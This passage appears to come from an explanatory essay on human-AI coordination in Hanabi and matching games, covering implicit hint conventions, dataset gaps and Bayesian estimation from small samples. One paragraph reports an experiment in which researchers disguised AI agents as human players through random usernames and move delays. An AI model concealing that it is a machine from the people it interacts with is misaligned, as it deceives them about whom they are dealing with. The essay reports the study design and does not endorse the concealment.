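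In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) tested whether players' choices convey more than the literal content of their hints. For each card played, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the hints' literal content and the visible cards. For example, if a card has eight equally likely identities and three are playable, the probability of failure is 5/8. They then subtracted the actual failure rate.

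Human pairs on hanab.live failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal information implied. For agents trained by off-belief learning, the difference rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. Agents at the higher levels therefore learned, without human data, to convey more than the literal content of their hints, which may help explain their high scores with the proxies. The measure doesn't show how much more they conveyed, or whether people and agents read the same meaning into a hint.

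Fukushima and colleagues also analysed 2,040 games between people and three kinds of agent. People took similar risks with all three, with a 38% to 41% chance of failure based on literal information alone. They actually failed 14.4% of the time with one agent that chose hints to prompt a particular action, and 34.4% of the time with an agent that did not. People apparently trusted hints about equally whether or not the agent chose them to convey more than their literal information. This gives some reason to hope that habits learned with people carry over to machines, but people may also misread an agent that doesn't share those habits.

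Another limitation of the released games is that they exclude every game that scored below 13 or ended through too many mistakes, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) points out. The completed games in the set average 23.45, compared with 18.52 in a wider sample from the same site. An agent trained only on the released games has no examples of people whose coordination broke down.

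One test with live players is encouraging. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents trained with human data played Hanabi with a wide range of people, and both did better than human experts with more than 500 hours of experience. The agents tended to do better than the experts with less skilled partners, while the experts clearly did better with other experts, though the groups were small. The agents had random usernames and waited before each move to hide that they were machines. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to fit in with people who may take them for human, which is easier than coordinating with someone who knows her partner is a machine.

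### Where there is too little data

Hanabi has over 100,000 recorded games because people play it for fun, but there is no comparable dataset for one-shot matching games. The Nottingham number tasks produced 264 choices, and Faillo and colleagues' study of changing payoffs had 126 students and 18 games.

This matters more because a small change in payoffs can sharply change what people choose. In Faillo and colleagues' games, changing a single payoff by 1 could turn the most popular option into one that hardly anyone chose. An agent that had learned only from the original game would have been badly wrong about the changed one. A theory at least gives a reason to expect some changes to matter more than others.

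An agent needs more data when the share of people who choose the nine is closer to the break-even point. If 40% choose the nine in the four-card game, about 60 people making one choice each are enough to put the share two standard errors above the break-even point of 27%. If 23.9% choose the nine in the five-card game, it takes more than 1,500 people to put the share that far above the break-even point of 22%. A designer would rarely want to collect the larger sample, since choosing the wrong card would reduce the agent's average payoff by only 0.25.

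For a new task, someone usually has to collect the data first. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, recruited people to play a food-gathering game in order to build human-like test partners for it. Each person played ten games with automated partners, and eight of those games counted. Records like these have an advantage over those from hanab.live because they show how people play with a program.

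A designer with little data can start from a theory or an earlier experiment and update the estimate with new observations. Suppose the designer expects 40% of people to choose the nine in the four-card game and gives this guess the weight of 20 observations, eight of them nines. The agent then observes 30 people from a new population, and only three choose the nine. Its new estimate is (8 + 3)/(20 + 30) = 22%, below the break-even share of 27%, so it should switch to a ten.
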